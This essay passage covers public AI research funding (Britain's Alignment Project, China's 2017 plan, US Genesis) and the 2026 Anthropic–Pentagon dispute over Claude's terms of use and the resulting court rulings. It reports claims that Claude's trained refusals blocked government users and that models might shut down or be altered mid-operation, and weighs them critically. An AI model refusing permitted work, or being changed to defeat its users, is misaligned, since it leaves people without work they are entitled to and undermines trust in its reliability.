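Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has gone further than either American programme in setting an agenda for AI research. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with £15 million, funds work on *alignment*, which means making AI systems do what their developers intend, even when people can't easily check the results. The institute published a list of open problems, drawing on fields such as game theory and computational complexity, and invited researchers from any country to apply for grants of up to £1 million.

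The government wrote the list, companies helped to pay, and independent researchers do the work. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the first partners. By February 2026, further contributions, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, had raised the fund to £27 million. The institute had by then chosen about 60 projects in eight countries.

The fund's £27 million is about what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend on capital projects in half an hour. But few academics work on alignment, so 60 projects can noticeably enlarge the field. Some of the donors have a conflict of interest, because they sell the models that the researchers may criticise. It helps that a government body runs the fund and published the research problems before choosing the projects.

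China's government has more power over its companies, and in 2017 it tried to use that power to divide up the field. The State Council published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The science ministry then assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek.

General-purpose language models were not on that first list. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that drew the most attention for them, in January 2025, had grown out of a hedge fund and was not one of the ministry's chosen companies. The state had still helped indirectly, because Chinese universities must have trained most of DeepSeek's researchers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) reports that more than half of them had never left China to study or work.

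The DeepSeek case suggests that China gained more from training many people than from predicting which company should do what. But DeepSeek is only one company, and the ministry's chosen firms also made progress in their assigned fields. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on getting industries and households to use AI, which is easier to direct centrally than research.

### What a government can offer besides money

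A government that can't outspend the companies can still control things they need. Scientific data is the best example. Brookhaven National Laboratory started a collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, which Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. Under Genesis, NASA is offering more than 150 petabytes of observations, and the Department of Veterans Affairs is contributing health records and genetic data.

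An agency can attach conditions to such data. For example, it could require any company that trains a model on veterans' records to publish the model's error rate for different groups of patients. It would have to set this condition before releasing the data, because it loses most of its influence once the company has trained the model. It would also have to protect the patients' privacy, which may mean keeping the records on government computers.

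Test sites also give a government some influence over AI research. A company can write software to control a particle accelerator or a nuclear reactor, but it needs somewhere to test that software. The Energy Department can decide which experiments happen on its machines and require the teams to report failures.

Some research problems are also secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, wants AI that can trace debris from a nuclear explosion back to its source. Only governments have much of the data this requires, so companies can hardly start without government help. IFP lists classified research, basic science and coordination of the power grid as the areas where the government adds most. But secrecy limits the wider benefit of such work, as it did with naval charts of the sea floor.

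A guaranteed purchase would change little for general AI models, which already have plenty of customers. It could work for a product with few private buyers, such as software that runs on classified networks and warns analysts when a model is being used in conditions where it hasn't been tested. The government would have to state in advance how many errors the software must catch and how many false alarms it could raise. If nobody knows how to measure these, that research has to come before the guarantee.

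Energy and permits may give officials the most bargaining power. Companies need sites with large amounts of electricity, and in 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge and Idaho, for private data centres. A lease for a one-gigawatt centre could reserve 2% of the computing, or roughly 20 megawatts' worth of machines, for public researchers. If the conditions were too demanding, companies would build on private land instead. But even a small share of such a large centre could be worth more to universities than many of their grants.

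### Problems that will last five years

Even a well-funded agenda could be out of date before it ended. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the longest task a model can complete at least half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

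If the trend continued, task length would grow nearly sixfold during a nine-month Genesis project, about a thousandfold during a three-year one, and about 100,000-fold over five years. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so after five years they would be completing software tasks that would take a person more than a thousand years of work. That figure is too uncertain to plan on, because the trend could slow and success at software doesn't mean success at running a laboratory. But even if task length doubled only once a year, it would grow 32-fold in five years, enough to upset most detailed plans.

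For each problem on an agenda, officials could ask whether a much better model would solve it or make it more urgent. One topic in the Genesis call is translating old supercomputer programs into modern code. Scientists need this done, but companies are already making their models better at this kind of work, so a five-year project would probably be a waste. Building software that helps today's models use laboratory equipment would probably also be a waste if the next models can do without it.

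Measurements of the physical world should keep their value much longer. To learn how a new alloy behaves after years inside a reactor, engineers need samples exposed to radiation. AI can suggest which alloys to test and may reduce the number of experiments, but better models would make good measurements more useful.

Research on checking AI becomes more urgent as models improve. An engineer can review a program that took a model the equivalent of an hour to write, but reviewing a year's worth of work is much harder. AI Quantified and the Alignment Project both address how people can trust results they can't fully check. AI may also do much of this research, and could quickly solve some of the problems on the British list. The government would then need people who could tell whether the answers were right, so training them is a fairly safe investment.

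Individual tests don't last as long, because models soon score too well for a test to distinguish between them. A team that writes new tests every year stays useful, as DARPA's annual speech contests did. The government could commit to the team for five years without deciding now what it should test in 2031.

This suggests fixing the questions for several years and reviewing the methods every few months. The six-month reviews in Genesis agreements give officials a better chance to change course than Japan's Fifth Generation planners had, if they are willing to stop projects. Government procedures may still be too slow. About four months passed between the Genesis call for proposals and the first selections, which is longer than METR's doubling time. If a commercial model solves a team's problem in the tenth month of a three-year award, a programme manager should be able to move the money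 to a harder problem without waiting for the energy secretary's yearly update of the list.

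## Disputes over autonomous weapons and terms of use

Advocates of a joint research agenda hope a government and a company can agree on limits on military AI before either depends on the other. In the United States, most such limits now come from the Pentagon's own rules and from companies' terms of sale.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it reissued in January 2023. As War on the Rocks points out, the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

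The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or particular groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile is semi-autonomous if an officer fires it at one formation of enemy tanks and it picks a tank from that formation. It is autonomous if the officer sends it to find any tank of a certain model, because a model of tank does not count as a particular group.

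The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". It could mean that an officer approves every shot, or only that an officer decides where and when to release drones that then choose their own targets.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The officials check that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise break off or ask for instructions. They also consider the risk to people and things that are not targets. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. Before it enters service, testers must try it in realistic conditions, including against possible enemy countermeasures.

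The main exemption from this senior review covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or government agencies outside the defence department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic objects in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the rules do not apply to the CIA, the police or border control.

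These rules don't fit language models well. A weapon system that finds and ranks targets is still semi-autonomous if an operator makes the final selection, so it needs no senior review. On the first day of this year's war with Iran, American forces using software that suggests targets struck one about every 86 seconds. Many officers shared the work, so each may have had much longer per target. But a rule about who makes the selection does little to ensure that the person has time to think.

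### Google and Project Maven

Google began work in 2017 on Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to have computers search drone video. Most of its employees learned about the work only in early 2018. Thousands signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to keep Google out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google replied that its software only flagged objects for people to look at. In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract, which was due to end in 2019.

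A few days later, Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for other technology whose main purpose was to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance that broke international norms. It said it would still work with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

Google's employees had no legal right to choose its customers, but they had influence because the company badly needed AI engineers, who could easily find work elsewhere. They had no such influence over the Pentagon, which continued Project Maven and soon had Palantir working on it. Similarly, after the campus protests of 1969, two laboratories left their universities and kept their military contracts.

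Google's pledge was a company policy that no outsider could enforce, and it lasted less than seven years. Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Two of its executives justified the change by saying that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. By May 2026 Google had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon had by then ordered its officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in contracts for AI services, so Google's agreement presumably contains one.

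### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic wrote its limits into the terms its military customers accepted, which gave those limits more legal force than Google's pledge. The fullest public account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, but neither side disputes most of the facts she sets out.

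American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 their terms of use were looser than ordinary customers' and allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. Once it had supplied a model, it could not change the model or shut it down. It also could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

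The limits caused no recorded trouble for well over a year. During that time the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the July 2025 prototype agreement. In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for its staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

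From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's head of research, Emil Michael, negotiated by email and exchanged drafts. Amodei defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and that a mistake could be very grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address".

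The surveillance argument applies, for example, to the phone location records that American agencies have bought from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Analysts could read only a small fraction of such records, which gave people some practical privacy. A language model could use all of them to profile every person in a city, and this would require no new law.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The clause still forbids illegal uses, but the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what was legal, often in secret. Using AI in an autonomous weapon that had passed the reviews in Directive 3000.09 would be lawful, and so might using it in one that went into service under a waiver. The directive is departmental policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without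 asking Congress.

### The ultimatum and the two designations

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a danger.

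Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to these two uses.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and said no military contractor could do any business with it. The ban would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

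The paperwork came afterwards. In a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, Michael wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said "I think we are very close here".

Hegseth used two laws with similar purposes. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court, because challenges under the newer law must go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

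| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Concern in Congress in 2010 about attacks on military systems through a globalised computer industry | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | The same acts, or extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
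| What can officials do? | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Exclude a supplier from an agency's contracts and from subcontracts for its work |
| Which court decided? | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

### Why two courts disagreed

On 26 March, Lin blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and left it free to move to other suppliers by lawful means.

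Her final ruling in August went much further, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond before acting, and that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The government admitted procedural errors in the § 3252 designation. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president's directive had violated the separation of powers.

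Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, but by August the government accepted that Anthropic had no access to models already in use and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government still argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic, which might secretly alter a new model before delivery. Lin thought the distrust came from Anthropic's statements to the press, since Michael had cited them repeatedly in the memorandum.

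Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), treated the case as a contract dispute. He wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a term that officials considered essential, not because it supported more regulation of AI. He found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair opportunity to object.

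Katsas also thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry about Claude. Anthropic trains it to refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. Reuters quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. The judges had shown the same concern at the May hearing, where Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

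The evidence for this worry is weaker than the ruling implies. The government repeatedly cited an episode involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one. Lin found no evidence that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's fix. In another episode, Michael says, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's role in an overseas military operation while talking to a software supplier. But Amodei told the Pentagon before the designations that the company had no objection.

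Katsas still has a point, because nobody can list in advance every request a model will refuse. But the Pentagon's replacements for Claude also come from companies that train their models to refuse some requests. If unpredictability alone made a model a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could exclude any frontier AI company it chose.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, she read the 2018 law as covering suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, and thought the law's history concerned hostile states. Openly enforcing a contractor's own terms is different from sabotage or manipulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words suggest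 it had other threats in mind.

The wording of the two laws explains some of the disagreement. One refers to "an adversary" and the other to "any person", and an American company that negotiates in public fits the second term more easily. The two cases also covered different measures. The D.C. Circuit upheld Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, whereas Lin also dealt with a government-wide ban and a boycott by every defence contractor. The Pentagon's wish for an "any lawful use" clause could explain why it stopped buying Claude, but not why an aircraft maker's customer service department had to stop too.

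The government's lawyers seem to have recognised this. They told Lin's court that the § 3252 designation still let contractors use Claude in work for other customers, and even as a tool to write software for national security systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

### The position in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the September ruling. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade group for computer and communications companies, also criticised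 the ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk.

Appeals courts rarely agree to rehear a case before all their judges. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will in Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. Until the court acts, the § 4713 exclusion stands, and neither the Pentagon nor its contractors can use Claude for the department's work. The § 3252 designation and the government-wide ban remain struck down, though the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

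Other parts of the government never entirely stopped working with the company. Lin cites press reports from April that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### Who should decide

The government's first argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has only two limits, but the Pentagon has thousands of suppliers. If each had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander might need a lawyer to find out how the equipment could be used. People who like Anthropic's limits might also dislike another company's, such as a refusal, on principle, to let its software help defend an ally.

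Its second argument is about reliable supply, since a military that plans around a tool needs to know that the tool and its next version will work. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. The company was offering some flexibility, but an officer with minutes to stop an attack could hardly rely on phoning the company first.

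Anthropic's case starts with the failures its engineers have seen in Claude. Amodei presented the two limits as a warning about those failures, not as advice on how to run a war. The company also argues that some surveillance would violate Americans' rights even where no law clearly forbids it. It says it never tried to force the military to keep to its terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company thinks the government punished it for speaking publicly.

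The argument from elected authority gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to penalise one that would rather not sell. Lin reported that Anthropic feared the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than 100 business customers asked what the measures meant for them.

The arguments for Anthropic's two limits differ in strength. The reliability argument against autonomous weapons gets weaker as models improve, and it supports testing Claude before using it in a weapon more than it supports a permanent refusal. The argument against surveillance will last longer, since better models make surveillance more effective. But it is an argument about what the law should be, and a company's engineers have no special knowledge of that.

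The government later dealt with part of its supply problem without excluding any supplier. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 required suppliers to get government approval before disabling, degrading or changing a model that troops depend on. Both supply chain laws allow exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Lin found no record of what the Pentagon had considered. A rule like the June one would have addressed the fear that Anthropic might change Claude during a war, though it would not have guaranteed that Claude obeyed every instruction.

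### Leaving the rules to Congress

The two courts ruled on what the Pentagon could do to a supplier that objected, but neither decided whether the military should use AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Katsas wrote that the president and the defence secretary must balance the competing risks, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Unless Congress passes a law, that leaves the decision to officials who can change their minds.

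Several commentators on the dispute want Congress to do this. A law would be public and bind every supplier, and a new defence secretary could not cancel it with a memorandum.

Congress has so far let the Pentagon decide what Directive 3000.09 says, but has asked to be kept informed. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the relevant committees within 30 days when it changes the directive. The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These reports help legislators notice a change of policy but do not prevent the Pentagon from making one.

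A statute on autonomous weapons would have to be more precise than the Pentagon directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". If it required a person to approve every target, a ship's guns could not respond to 20 missiles arriving at once, so it would need something like the directive's exemption for defence. It would also have to specify who could waive the rules, for how long, and whether Congress would be notified. If it covered only the Pentagon, its limits would not apply to the CIA.

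Surveillance would need separate rules because Directive 3000.09 does not cover it. Congress could, for example, require a warrant before an agency used AI to build a profile of an American from records it had bought. Such a rule would address Amodei's objection whichever company's model the agency used.

Laws are slow to change, though. Even the Pentagon took more than ten years to replace the first version of its directive, from 2012. A statute that named an acceptable error rate for today's models could soon be obsolete. It would probably last longer if it specified who must approve a weapon and what evidence they needed, and left the numbers to regulations. Congress might also choose weaker limits than Anthropic's, in which case a company that objected would face the same dispute again.

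European companies face a similar gap. As Constantin points out, the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European laboratory that refused a military use would therefore have to rely on its contract.

### Whether a research contract would have prevented the dispute

Suppose the Pentagon had signed a five-year research contract with Anthropic in 2024 instead of starting with a finished model. The contract's first question might have been when a language model can be trusted to tell a soldier from a civilian.

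A research contract would have suited the autonomous weapons half of the dispute very well. Amodei and Michael disagreed about these weapons partly because nobody had agreed how reliable Claude was, or how reliable it would have to be. A contract could have kept Claude out of such weapons until it passed a test designed by both sides and run by an independent laboratory.

Such a test would be demanding but possible. If the two sides agreed that the model must mistake a civilian for a soldier less than once in 10,000 cases, a model with an error rate of exactly one in 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 independent cases without a mistake (0.9999^30,000). A model that made no mistakes in 30,000 cases would therefore meet the standard with roughly 95% confidence. This holds only if the test cases resemble those the model would face in a war, and finding out whether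 they do would itself require research.

Directive 3000.09 already makes the Pentagon's head of research responsible for research priorities on autonomous weapons, including new ways of testing them and minimum standards of reliability. Michael, who holds that job, spent the winter negotiating contract language with Anthropic. At the same time, his office could have been paying for the research that would show who was right.

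An early contract would also have let both sides leave with little disruption. If they could not agree about surveillance, they would have found out before officers were using Claude to help choose targets.

But the two sides did settle the limits early. Both restrictions were in the original terms, and the Pentagon accepted them, renewed its interest in Claude and praised the results. The agreement broke down when a new policy required every supplier to accept an "any lawful use" clause. A five-year contract signed in 2024 would have run through a presidential election, and the new defence secretary could have reopened or ended it just as easily. American agencies can normally cancel a contract for their own convenience if they pay what they owe.

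The order of 9 January applies to contracts under which the Pentagon buys AI services. A pure research contract might have fallen outside it, but the Pentagon would have wanted to use successful results, and the dispute would have begun then, later and with more at stake. Wartime officials changed the patent terms for atomic research at a similar stage.

With more at stake, the two sides would probably also have depended more on each other. Claude was already slow to replace after about two years of use. After five years of joint research, the Pentagon's engineers would have built more around it, and Anthropic's staff would have had more projects to lose. Hegseth could have threatened those projects as well as the company's sales, and Anthropic could have threatened to withdraw the people who understood the work. Both sides would have had more reason to compromise because walking away would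 have been harder, but the stronger side would also have had more reason to insist on its terms.

The Pentagon could reduce this danger by spreading the research across several institutions. If three universities and two companies studied how to test a model's judgement and published their methods, the Pentagon would not need any one of them to agree to a particular use. The research would still help it decide whether to put a model in a weapon. But such contracts avoid dependence by excluding a company's main product, so they would not settle the terms on which the Pentagon uses that product.

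Testing would not have settled the dispute over the surveillance limit. If Claude had passed every accuracy test, Amodei's objection would have been stronger, because an accurate system is better at tracking people. The Pentagon and Anthropic could have written a ban on such surveillance into a research contract, but they had already written one into the terms of use.

The September ruling makes an early agreement harder to reach. The case for settling terms in advance depends on a company being able to refuse them and lose only the contract. When Anthropic refused a term, the Pentagon excluded its model from the department's supply chain, and the court approved the exclusion. The majority was considering a model already built into military systems, so the ruling may not cover an exclusion that follows a failed negotiation over research. A company that sells to defence contractors would still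 have to consider the risk of exclusion before negotiating.
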